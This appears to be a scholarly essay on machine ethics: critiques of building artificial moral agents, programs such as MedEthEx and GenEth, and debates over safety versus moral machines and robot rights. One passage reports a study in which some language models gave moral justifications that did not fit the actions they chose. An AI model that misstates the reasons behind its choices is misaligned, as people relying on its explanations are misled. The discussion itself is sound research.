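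Berry suggests thinking of some problems as ethically "uncomputable" because society considers them inappropriate for computers, even if a computer could solve them. If Weizenbaum's limit is of this kind, it concerns which tasks people should hand over to computers and does not rule out building a machine and studying it.

### How much do we fail to understand?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), at Delft, made the most direct attack on the field in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for building such machines and rejected all of them. They wanted to shift the burden of proof to the builders. Two of their objections are about what we know.

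The first concerns normative knowledge. Some enthusiasts expect machines to be better moral reasoners than people because machines would be impartial and never get tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that the programmers would have to understand how anyone comes to know moral truths, or at least know enough for the machine to learn something that works. Every theory of moral epistemology, the study of such knowledge, faces serious philosophical objections. There may be no moral truths, or some that people cannot know. If a machine produced a new moral truth, we would have to accept it on faith. Consistency would not help either, because a machine that started with the wrong principles would keep giving wrong answers.

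Some machine ethicists hope to learn about human morality by building artificial moral agents. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's second objection is that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason. They cite psychological work suggesting that emotion, irrelevant features of the situation and our evolutionary past all influence moral judgment, although they admit that each of these findings is intensely debated. A machine that emulated human morality would have to combine all of these factors. It might also need emotions of its own, which they thought were not even on the horizon.

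*Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016) illustrates how much is unsettled. An engineer who believes that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks might hope to build a "moral microscope" that detects them. But we could check its readings only against our own considered judgments, so it is unclear when we should believe the machine over ourselves. An engineer who thinks that people project morality onto a neutral world can only try to simulate what people do, as a forecaster's model simulates the weather.

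Philosophers also disagree about whether a moral judgment is a belief or something more like a desire, and whether someone who judges that stealing is wrong must have at least some motivation not to steal. If moral judgment does require motivation, a psychopath who can sort right from wrong without caring about it does not really make moral judgments. The same would be true of a machine that sorted cases correctly but was not motivated by anything. Frank and Klincewicz nevertheless think that engineers should not wait for philosophers to agree. They point out that research on consciousness has gone ahead without agreement about what consciousness is, and that philosophers now draw on its results.

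All this is good evidence that we lack a full explanation of moral judgment, but much weaker evidence that we do not know what is right. People know that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though there are serious objections to every theory of how they know it.

Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher at the National University of Colombia, made a similar point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. The contributors answered the critique separately and often disagreed with one another. Rosas thought that demanding standards of moral truth before building anything brought in "philosophical skepticism where it does not belong." He argued that few of us would dismiss the declaration of human rights and democratic legal systems as a fiction, so we already have a minimal body of knowledge that machines should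 share. He acknowledged that it is hard to say what to do when rights conflict, but he thought that compromises are possible and that we are "far from arguing in the dark."

This seems enough to answer anyone who says we have no normative knowledge at all. But the statements people agree on are fairly general, and particularists doubt that such statements settle particular cases. Two doctors can both accept a right to life and a right to refuse treatment, and still disagree about a patient who is confused some of the time. Rosas also did not discuss explanatory knowledge at this point, so the pessimists' second claim is still true of that kind of knowledge.

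Michael and Susan Anderson, who were among his co-authors, argued that people should not allow a machine to act on its own in any domain where there is no consensus about how it ought to behave. They thus accept a prohibition based on ignorance, but only in those domains.

### Telling an imitation from the real thing

The argument that we can build only imitations of moral judgment because we cannot explain it assumes that we must understand a skill to build it. Formosa and Ryan doubt this assumption in *Making Moral Machines*, a later defence of the field. They note that people struggle to write down the algorithm of an expert Go player, yet machines have become experts at Go. They think something similar may happen with morality, especially if machines learn from cases.

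If they are right, engineers might produce moral judgment without understanding it. A pessimist can then make the weaker claim that we could not tell whether the engineers had succeeded. That is enough to support the rest of the argument, because relying on something that may be an imitation is also risky. The weaker claim is better than the original because the pessimist does not have to prove that engineers cannot produce real moral judgment.

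Haas and colleagues call this difficulty in large language models the "facsimile problem," as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains. They distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model may perform well with or without competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says it is hard to assess whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem "or reproducing patterns from its training data." For example, philosophers have published a great deal about runaway trains, so a sensible answer about one is little evidence of moral reasoning.

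Some evidence supports this worry. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined how 13 language models explained their answers to moral dilemmas, using a well-known six-stage scale of moral development. Regardless of their size, design or the wording of the prompts, the models overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages, at which people appeal to general principles. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in humans. Some models also gave justifications that did not fit the actions they chose. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that the models learned the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning during the training meant to make them behave well, but they note that their evidence for this cause is only correlational.

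The study shows that nobody should infer good moral judgment from fine moral language, but it does not show that the models lack moral judgment. Only some of them gave reasons that did not match their choices, and people do this too. Researchers can also look for the mismatch, so the problem is not hopeless.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) propose more demanding tests. They complain that existing tests rely too much on scenarios whose morally relevant features have already been highlighted, and mostly check the verdict. They would instead test whether a model can identify the relevant features for itself, weigh them, attach moral reasons to them, combine them into a coherent judgment, and notice when it needs more information. A model that did all this well on unfamiliar cases would be much harder to dismiss as an imitation. Whoever marks these tests must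 be able to recognise good answers, but no one has to explain human moral judgment.

Another 2019 co-author, Ben Byford, who presents a podcast on machine ethics, thought the distinction hardly mattered. He compared it to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. If we care only about a machine's behaviour, he argued, the outcome is the same whether or not we call it moral.

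This would be a good reply if the outcome were the same in every case. But people test a machine on some cases and then use it on others. An imitation is most likely to fail in a case that closely resembles familiar ones but differs in a detail that matters. Dancy thought moral life was full of such cases.

### Trusting a judge without a guarantee

Erica Neely, a philosopher at Ohio Northern University, questioned whether it is wrong to rely on moral judgment that nobody can vouch for, as people do all the time. Neely called it unreasonable to make machines wait until we have established that some set of principles is definitely correct, because we do not ask this of humans. People already face ethical situations and have to act, and a machine in such a situation would have to do the best it could, "just like the rest of us."

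Her reply defeats any version of the argument that demands certainty. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins come close to demanding it when they say that a machine's moral consistency benefits the public only if we know the moral truths in advance. But a pessimist can ask for much less. We trust a nurse or a judge largely because we have long experience of how people behave and how they go wrong, and we have very little such experience with new machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins observe that most of us assume a random person will not intentionally harm us, and Neely asks why we should assume that a random machine would. The pessimist does not need that assumption, because if we have no idea what a machine would do, that is a good enough reason not to put it in charge of a hospital ward.

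Machines differ from people in two further ways. Human beings cannot avoid moral situations, as Neely says, but a machine usually faces one because somebody decided to put it there. A machine's mistakes can also spread quickly. Dancy liked the idea that engineers could copy practical competence from one machine to the next, but they could copy an error just as easily.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and his colleague Vanderelst made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code. Winfield explained that this was easy because a few lines contained all of the robot's ethical rules, and he concluded that artificial moral agents are unusually vulnerable to hackers. But he and Vanderelst understood this robot very well, so the danger did not come from ignorance. A machine that learned its behaviour from thousands of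 examples might be harder to corrupt with a single edit, but it might also be harder to inspect.

The danger of relying on an imitation therefore depends on what the machine decides, how soon someone would notice a mistake, and whether anyone could then correct it. Because the danger is considerable in some uses and slight in others, it does not support prohibiting all of them.

### Safe machines instead of moral ones

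The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey would avoid the problem by not calling machines "ethical". According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, she objects to the misuse of the word in the quest for moral machines and wants people to make "safe" machines instead. Formosa and Ryan list her among those who see such machines as tools and hold their developers or owners wholly responsible for what the machines do.

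Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have much the same view. They point out that lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and that nobody had proposed moral reasoning as a safety feature before machine ethicists did. They also quote Noel Sharkey, another critic of the field, who called the word "moral" a linguistic "trojan horse" because it brings in related human concepts that have nothing to do with how a computer works. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that users who hear the word will believe that a robot cares about them.

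Safety is an attractive goal for anyone who thinks we do not understand moral judgment, because an engineer can find out what injures people without knowing how they decide what they owe one another. But safety does not cover everything people want from a machine. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher who also contributed to the 2019 paper, imagines a very ill patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating. Her robot carer goes on feeding her. It never hurts her physically, so it is safe, but it is arguably doing something wrong. Formosa and Ryan add that a merely safe robot will not push you into a river but will not try to pull you out either. Safety also cannot settle what to do when protecting one person endangers another. Formosa and Ryan conclude that the choice between safe machines and moral ones is a false dichotomy.

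These cases show that safety is not enough, but not yet that the machine itself has to make a moral evaluation. Fossa's robot would behave better if its designers had decided beforehand that it must stop when a competent patient refuses food, and this would be operational morality in Allen's sense. Someone who shares Sharkey's view could accept such a rule and still refuse to call the robot moral. The rule does not help if the patient is competent only on some days and the designers have not said what to do on the others. Somebody then has to exercise judgment, but it could be a nurse rather than the robot.

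### From ignorance to a ban

The claim that we should not rely on a machine is different from the claim that we should not build it. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots at Charles Sturt University in Australia, agreed with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that the lack of a settled moral epistemology is a barrier to programming morality, but he thought this was "why more research needs to be done, not why it needs to stop." In the meantime, he would let machines make ethical decisions only in predetermined situations, and would always put safety first.

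Winfield went further and argued that building machines is itself a way to understand morality. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman: "what I cannot create, I do not understand". If this is how we learn, we should not have to understand moral judgment before we build anything, because building is part of how we come to understand it. Winfield used robots to test the theory that minds predict the consequences of possible actions by simulating them internally. In one set of experiments, a robot tried to stop others from falling into a hole and could not always save everyone. Winfield concluded from this work that it is a fallacy to expect robots to resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans do. He also admitted that such simple experiments are far from explaining human morality.

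Feynman's remark implies that we have to create a thing to understand it, but not that creating it is enough. People have built large language models without understanding very well how they work. Winfield's method is more promising because his robots are simple enough for him to see why they act as they do. It also largely avoids the objection that people do not reason by ethical theories, since he is testing a hypothesis about cognition. He may learn only a little this way, but it is hard to see why he should have to stop.

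Van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed a moratorium only on the commercialization of robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", which they said would protect the public while leaving academics free to study the issues. They also thought that nobody had given a good reason to sell such robots and that moral reasoning added no important function to them, so their case did not rest on ignorance alone. Poulsen's reply is therefore effective against a ban on research, but not against a ban on sales.

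Winfield did answer the actual proposal, calling it premature because only a handful of laboratory prototypes could reason explicitly about ethics and their commercial development had not started. That was reasonable in 2019 but is now out of date. Kilov and colleagues write that language models are increasingly deployed in situations that demand moral competence, whatever their makers say about their reasoning skills.

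The wording of the moratorium therefore matters. If it covers only robots that their makers claim have ethical reasoning skills, a company could comply by dropping the claim and selling the same machine. Customers would be less likely to think the machine cared about them, which would solve part of the problem, but the machine would still make the same decisions. A regulator who wanted to restrict those decisions would have to specify which ones call for moral judgment, and would need some understanding of moral judgment to do so.

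## The argument that enough is known to build limited systems

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach thought that engineers, like regulators, needed some understanding of moral judgment, and that engineers already had enough to start. They also argued that machines were acting in situations where morality matters, whether or not people wanted them to, and that a machine sensitive to a few moral considerations is better than one sensitive to none.

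### Machines that already decide

Allen once drove from Texas to California without using one of his credit cards until he had nearly reached the Pacific. The card company's computer flagged his account because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of purchases leading there. He could not buy petrol with the card until he had explained himself to a human agent by phone. Allen and colleagues admitted that a tank of fuel is rarely of great moral importance, but asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied someone they loved a life-saving operation. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen added that machines were helping to allocate hospital resources and even guarding national borders.

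*Moral Machines* also cites the American power blackout of 2003, when software at power plants began shutting them down and left almost no time for anyone to intervene. Peter Danielson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objected that it puts power-grid controllers in the same category as programs that collect personal data from the web. A company that collects data has time for a human to decide, unlike the operator of a power grid, so it has no excuse for leaving people out of the decision.

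Allen and Wallach did not think it mattered for practical purposes whether such machines would really be moral agents. *Artificial Morality*, by Allen, Smit and Wallach, made it a principal goal to design agents that act as if they were moral agents. In a passage from *Moral Machines* that Allen posted on the forum, he and Wallach wrote that automated systems that rank their options by moral criteria are preferable, all things considered, to systems that ignore moral issues.

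This is hard to deny if the two systems would do the same job. But Allen and colleagues also expected that a capacity for moral decisions would let people use machines in settings that might otherwise seem too risky. In those settings, the alternative to a partly sensitive machine is often a nurse or a train driver, who may be much more sensitive.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh raised a related objection on the forum, asking why anyone needs a machine with more than the operational morality of, say, a speed limiter. He suggested that if we give machines more tasks than we can supervise, perhaps we should give them fewer. Allen replied that people already leave systems with at best a rudimentary operational morality unsupervised, so it was unclear why they would insist on supervising better ones. A driverless delivery van has no passenger who could take over, and competition might eliminate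 supervised systems, which are more expensive.

Allen may well have been right about the market, but a prediction about what companies will do does not justify their doing it. There are also other ways to avoid the problem. Danielson points out that lifts are robot trains with no trolley problems, because their shafts keep people off the track. Surgical robots can work in an ethically demanding field because a surgeon controls them closely.

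### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

Allen and colleagues thought some moral decisions might be quite easy to implement, while others were well beyond what anyone then knew how to simulate. For example, if engineers treated ethics as a set of constraints on a program, they might get a "bounded morality", in which the machine would behave inoffensively as long as it met only the kinds of situation its designers had predicted.

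In a top-down design, the constraints come from a moral theory or a list of rules. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes one of the simplest examples, a program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. The user lists everyone an action would affect and estimates how pleasant or unpleasant it would be for each person, from +2 to −2. The user also says whether the effect is very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results.

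Suppose an action is somewhat likely to give Ann great pleasure (2 × 0.5 = 1) and very likely to annoy Ben a little (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8). The total is 0.2, so Jeremy would rank the action above doing nothing if doing nothing scores zero. The arithmetic is simple, but a person has to supply every estimate. Allen and colleagues feared that a machine working out the consequences for itself would never finish, because the consequences are essentially limitless. Most ethicists also think Bentham's theory gives the wrong answer in some cases, such as when it permits killing one person to save five.

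Bottom-up design relies on learning or artificial evolution instead of a theory. Allen and colleagues thought that imitating child development might be the most practicable route, but they doubted it would be dependable for machines because it is unreliable even in humans. *Moral Machines* adds that a capacity that evolves in a simulated world may not work in the physical one.

A hybrid design combines top-down principles with bottom-up learning. Allen told his Austrian interviewer that moral agency combines both kinds of process, and that machines built this way were still a long way off. Learning can make a machine responsive to details that no theory mentions, while explicit principles give people something to check its behaviour against. However, the case for hybrids relies heavily on the faults of purely top-down and purely bottom-up designs, and a hybrid could easily inherit both sets.

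Danielson thought Wallach and Allen had dismissed top-down design too quickly. Their book calls it "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions", but they were mostly considering grand theories and the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya began instead with verdicts about runaway-train cases that are shared by people from many backgrounds. They found that these verdicts fit the principle of double effect, which says roughly that one may cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means to it. They wrote the principle into a logic program, which can explain its choices in terms people understand.

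Danielson also questioned the decision to model machines on human morality, which has to cover everything. The roboticist Ronald Arkin could bypass most ethical theory in his design for military robots because he could use the agreed international rules of war. Danielson suggested that our experience with dogs, which can learn to follow some rules but remain their owners' responsibility, would be a more useful guide for the foreseeable future. He was criticising Allen and Wallach, but his suggestion supports their argument for limited systems because it reduces how much anyone needs to know to build them.

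### A program for patients who refuse treatment

The best evidence for the optimists in 2011 was probably MedEthEx, the medical-ethics program by Anderson and colleagues that Allen mentioned to Dancy. It gives advice on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment.

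The program compares the two options by scoring each on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Scores run from −2, for seriously violating a duty, to +2, for satisfying it as fully as possible. An option gets +2 for avoiding harm if it will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 if it will probably lead to severe harm that the health worker could have prevented. It gets +2 for doing good if it will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly, and −2 if the other option would have done so.

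Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if she does not. For a decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand the situation well enough and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain, medication or irrational fear.

There are three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy, which makes 18 possible cases. The researchers trained the program on four of them. The scores below are for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order.

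| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| a drug that only relieves the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| chemotherapy that would give a few more months of life, in the false belief that the cancer has gone | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
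| safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The answers came from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist, whose views reflected a general consensus, according to the researchers. The researchers also gave the program each case with the two options swapped, as an example of a wrong answer. The program then used inductive logic programming, which looks for rules that fit all the right examples and none of the wrong ones.

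It learned to prefer one option to the other if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The option is ahead by 3 or more on autonomy.
- It is behind by no more than 1 on avoiding harm, 3 on doing good and 1 on autonomy.
- It is ahead by 1 or more on avoiding harm, and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It is ahead by 3 or more on doing good, and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.

The researchers stated this as the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate, to any degree, the duty to avoid harm, or would severely violate the duty to do good.

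In a new case, a woman with pneumonia refuses an antibiotic because she wrongly believes she is allergic to it. She will probably suffer severe harm without the drug, which would also improve her quality of life somewhat. On avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, trying again to persuade her scores +2, +1 and −1, and accepting her refusal scores −2, −1 and +1. Subtracting the second set from the first gives +4, +2 and −2. Trying again is 4 ahead on avoiding harm and only 2 behind on autonomy, so it meets the third condition. Accepting has the opposite differences, −4, −2 and +2, and meets none of the conditions, so the program recommends trying again.

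Now suppose that the danger to her is the same, but she knows she is not allergic and refuses because of a lifelong religious belief. Accepting now scores +2 for autonomy, which puts it ahead by 3, and the first condition is enough to make the program recommend accepting.

No set of fixed weights for the three duties could produce these recommendations from these scores. If a refusal is not fully autonomous and only some harm is at stake, trying again scores 2 points better than accepting on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy. The program recommends trying again, so a point on harm must count for more than a point on autonomy. But if a fully autonomous refusal will lead to severe harm, trying again scores 4 points better on harm and only 3 points worse on autonomy, and the program recommends accepting. This is why the researchers did not simply weigh and add up the duties. The result depends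 partly on the scale, though, because fixed weights would work if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2.

According to the researchers, the learned principle also gives the right answer in the other 14 cases. This is a modest result, because the problem is so small that a doctor could write down all 18 answers in a few minutes. The program accepts the refusal in all nine fully autonomous cases and in two of the other nine. It still supports Allen's claim. It needs some normative knowledge, in the form of answers that ethicists agree on, but almost no explanatory knowledge, since nobody had to discover how Buchanan and Brock reached their judgments.

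### GenEth and its examiners

MedEthEx could consider only its three duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) described a more flexible program that starts with no list of duties and builds one in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, says which action is better and names the features that matter. If two cases have identical features but opposite answers, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to find the difference between them.

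For example, the ethicist might want the car to take control from only one of two drivers who are speeding equally. The ethicist could then add that the other driver is taking someone to hospital. This partly answers Dancy's worry that small differences between situations can change what one should do, because the program can take account of a small difference once someone has pointed it out.

The Andersons demonstrated GenEth with six cases about when an automated system should take over from a driver. The five features were avoiding collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The program learned a principle with five alternative conditions, three of which mention only one feature. Under those three, an action is preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane, at avoiding a collision, or at preventing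 harm to people.

These conditions can conflict. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would mean steering back towards the pedestrian. Under the principle, each action is then preferable to the other, taking control because it is better at keeping the car in its lane and leaving the driver alone because it is better at preventing harm. The Andersons guaranteed consistency only for the training cases, and they acknowledged that so few cases could not cover everything an assisted-driving system might do. Adding another training case would fix this fault, but only if someone thought of the case.

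To check GenEth's principles, the Andersons put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The questions covered reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the program's training cases. Agreement on those questions shows that other ethicists share the verdicts used to train it. Only the other 40% could show whether its principles work for new cases.

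The ethicists disagreed with the program most about treatment refusal. Yet the Andersons had chosen medical ethics for their first program partly because they thought its specialists agreed more than other applied ethicists did. In 2014 they said that people were less likely to expect a machine to act in such a sensitive area, and that the clearer agreement in the other three areas was encouraging.

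### Allen's two criticisms

Allen mentioned his concerns about expertise and thin description to Dancy only briefly, but the programs show why those concerns matter.

When doctors disagree with a program that diagnoses pneumonia, an X-ray or a later test may show who was right. In the GenEth test, the only check on one ethicist's answer was the other ethicists' answers. If all five shared a mistake, the program would have learned it and then passed the test. The Andersons defend the method by arguing that ethicists agree about many particular cases, including which features are relevant. That is plausible, and copying ordinary behaviour instead has obvious drawbacks. But a patient could reasonably ask why the opinions of a few academics should settle how hard her doctor argues with her. Dancy wanted the machine to respond as a wise person would, and a wise person need not be a professional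 ethicist.

Thin description may be a more serious problem. MedEthEx receives the case of the woman with pneumonia as six numbers. If she had adopted her religious belief only last week, under pressure from her husband, her decision would be much less autonomous, but the program could not detect this. The health worker has to notice the pressure and score the case accordingly. Anderson and colleagues gave the program an interface that asks the user questions and converts the answers into scores, which helps. But people still do most of the moral perception, and the program combines the results.

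The Andersons considered their sparse descriptions a strength because they wanted to isolate the "distilled core of ethical decision making". They thought other parts of the machine should handle matters such as how probable a harm is, and supply the values for each feature. This is a sensible way to divide an engineering problem, and it may be good enough for an adviser whose user is a trained health worker. A robot that has to act alone would need those other parts, which the Andersons had not built for MedEthEx.

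### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Allen gave Coeckelbergh another example of a simple machine that might do no worse than people at a morally significant task. When a patient cannot speak for themselves, doctors commonly ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. Allen pointed to software that could make treatment decisions for such patients.

The software compares surprisingly well with patients' relatives. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, and their relatives or other representatives tried to guess the answers. The representatives were right about 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

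The following year the same researchers tested a simple rule, which assumes that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate. In a preliminary analysis, it predicted patients' choices about as accurately as their representatives did. In 2024 the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version that would use a language model adapted to a patient's own writings and records.

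This is predictive knowledge, and it is useful because people have already settled the moral question by deciding that the patient's own wishes should count. The software only has to estimate what those wishes were, not judge whether the patient would have chosen well. The example therefore supports Allen's claim that limited knowledge can be enough for a morally important task, but it provides little evidence about whether a machine could make moral judgments of its own.

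Equally accurate methods may also give the wrong treatment to different patients. A rule based on what most people want will fail people with unusual wishes, perhaps every time. A daughter may know that her father is unusual, although she may also confuse his wishes with her own. This is a reason to let her see the prediction and overrule it, and to prefer a personal predictor if one turns out to work.

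### Two rules for setting limits

The Andersons would use agreement among ethicists to decide what a limited system may do. In *GenEth*, they argued that machines should not make decisions about which ethicists genuinely disagree. Their later rule, in the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, covers whole domains. It is stricter if a single disputed kind of case is enough to exclude a machine from a domain. Which rule designers follow matters for a care robot, because it will face many decisions that nobody disputes and a few that ethicists argue about.

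Adam Poulsen would instead limit a machine's moral decisions to predetermined situations, where built-in safety measures could override them. His example is an autonomous wheelchair with sensors that stop it near obstacles. If an impatient user wants to steer and go faster, the chair can let her, which respects her independence, but it locks her out of the controls if she is about to hit someone. He would not allow a surgical robot to make ethical decisions at all, because a change of plan during an operation could injure the patient.

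Poulsen's rule is easier to apply, since an engineer can measure the distance to an obstacle without consulting ethicists. Poulsen would also let the wheelchair adapt to what its user values, within safe limits. The Andersons' rule might forbid this, because ethicists may disagree about how much risk a frail person should take for the sake of independence. Poulsen reports that participants in a 102-person study found a care robot that adapted in this way acceptable and usable. This is evidence that people would like such a robot, but not that it would make the right decisions.

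But "safety first" is itself a moral principle, and sometimes a bad one. A robot following it would probably keep feeding Fossa's patient, who is of sound mind and has decided to stop eating. The Andersons' rule does better here if ethicists agree that a competent adult may refuse food, as they seem to agree that one may refuse medicine.

The joint reply also discusses an elderly man who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons see a conflict between respecting his autonomy and preventing harm, and they would rely on his doctor. If she has asked to hear about heavy drinking because it could be a sign of depression or interfere with his medication, the robot should contact her and not bring the wine. Poulsen would always put wellbeing before pleasure. Erica Neely pointed out that the answer depends on what the robot is for and on how ill the man is. If he is dying and his carers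 are only trying to keep him comfortable, the wine may do him more good than harm.

Neely's version is difficult for both rules. Poulsen's designers would have to foresee the case and decide whether wellbeing includes the enjoyment of wine. The Andersons would have to find out whether ethicists agree about it. A robot that had learned only from patients expected to recover might not distinguish this case from those.

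A cautious designer could adopt both rules and let a machine decide only where ethicists agree, the designers have prepared for the situation, and a mistake would do little harm. The elder-care robot that the Andersons were developing could still do some useful work within these limits. It could remind a patient to take her medicine, offer to fetch things and look for signs that she was incapacitated. If she kept refusing a drug she badly needed, it could call a nurse.

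## Who holds which view, and how the label "science fiction" is used

In the 2000s, people who wanted to build even modest machines, such as a robot that fetches things and calls a nurse, expected to be accused of writing science fiction. Allen and colleagues answered this charge in 2006. They admitted that it might be fair if they were predicting that walking, talking machines would replace the people "to whom we now turn for moral guidance". But they said they were not futurists and had no interest in guessing what life would be like with a robot as a counsellor. They cared about the small steps that existing technology already made necessary.

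A year later, Wallach wrote in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007) that the subject was "stepping out of science fiction and moving into the laboratory". Little laboratory work existed yet. He thought the Andersons' medical adviser showed early promise but might not cope with more complex cases, and he called the results of Guarini's neural network mixed.

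Wallach saw some use in fiction. He began with Isaac Asimov's stories, in which three simple laws for robots keep conflicting, and cited Roger Clarke's suggestion that an engineer might conclude from them that laws are a poor way to make robots behave morally. By "science fiction" he seems to have meant questions too remote to work on yet. He called legal responsibility for machines "a distant speculative possibility", but thought reflecting on it helped clarify what people mean by moral agency. In a 2009 editorial for Philosophy Now, he again distinguished such speculation from the work of the foreseeable future, which would mainly be to make autonomous systems safe and have their actions reflect human values.

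Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the line elsewhere. He was trying to work out how to make a very advanced artificial intelligence friendly to humans, a project Allen regarded as remote, yet he called stories about resentful, rebellious robots "outright silly". According to *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, theorists like him considered such stories childish, although their own writings were still far removed from the practical work of building a moral machine. Allen, Wallach and Yudkowsky each put the line just beyond their own work. Few people work on what they consider fantasy, so the label is poor evidence of what is possible.

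### Robot rights and human cloning

On the 2011 forum, Allen used the label to limit what he would discuss. Joanna Bryson, who works on artificial intelligence and its ethics, complained that his work was missing moral philosophy. She thought he had to ask whether our moral code should treat machines as moral agents or as moral patients, beings that can be wronged. Allen replied that this was exactly the kind of "sci fi" he wanted to avoid.

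Allen defended his choice by describing a meeting a couple of years earlier, where some applied ethicists regretted thinking so much about human cloning that they missed the problems of implanting many embryos at once. They noticed these problems only after the case of "octomom", a woman who had eight babies following such a procedure. Allen thought robot rights could distract people from functional morality in the same way. He added that people should collectively think about both, and that he was only trying to redress the balance.

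The story is a good argument for watching nearby problems, but it doesn't rebut Bryson, who was recommending a choice rather than making a forecast. She argued that people can decide whether to build machines they would owe something to, and that they should decide not to. For example, a manufacturer could mass-produce a robot's body and back up its memory, so that nobody would have to treat the robot as irreplaceable. She also wanted a human to be legally and morally responsible for whatever a robot does. Designers could adopt both rules in 2011 without believing that robots with rights were coming.

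Part of the disagreement was about the term "artificial moral agent". As *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, the term can imply rights and responsibilities, but Allen was using it in the looser sense, which does not. Allen knew that somebody still has to be held responsible for the harm such a machine does, and he told another participant that some lawyers were paying too much attention to "the sci-fi issue of personhood" and too little to liability.

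Mark Coeckelbergh defended fiction. He thought it helped philosophers think about morality and could show engineers what kind of future people do or do not want. Allen did not disagree, and objected only to "always jumping to the sci fi" and overlooking the present.

### Rubin and the robots of 1921

Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, had made a much stronger case for fiction a few months earlier. In *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011), he argued that Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave us the word "robot", contains far more insight into moral machines than the work of Wallach, Allen or Yudkowsky.

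In the play, a factory sells artificial workers to the whole world, and they eventually kill every human but one. Rubin found as many as five competing ideas of what a moral robot would be in the play. Harry Domin, who runs the factory, wants obedient slaves that will free people from work. Helena Glory, a visitor, wants robots and humans to be equals. She gets a scientist to make several hundred robots more like people, and one of these starts the rebellion. Motives that seem kind help cause the disaster. Rubin thought that writers on machine ethics paid too little attention to people's motives for building moral machines.

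Rubin asked whether people would benefit from handing their responsibilities over to machines. In the play, women have stopped having children even before the massacre, and one character blames this on a life in which nobody needs to work. Rubin also doubted that Wallach and Allen could have a machine that was both autonomous and unable to make the wrong choices. He thought it would have to lack one of these properties, and he saw no reason to assume that it would lack autonomy.

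A playwright decides how the play ends, so *R.U.R.* is not evidence that real robots would turn out badly. Rubin was also unfair to describe Wallach and Allen as focused on a "post-human future", a description that fits Yudkowsky much better. They did not ignore human responsibility either. Wallach warned in 2007 that doctors might come to rely on an ethical adviser's recommendations, partly because ignoring them could look bad in court. *Moral Machines* argued that calling a machine a moral agent does not excuse the people behind it, just as someone who hires a contract killer cannot plead that the killer should have applied his own ethical standards. Allen asked in his New York Times essay, quoted in *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes*, whether talk of artificial moral agents contributes to "our own dehumanization".

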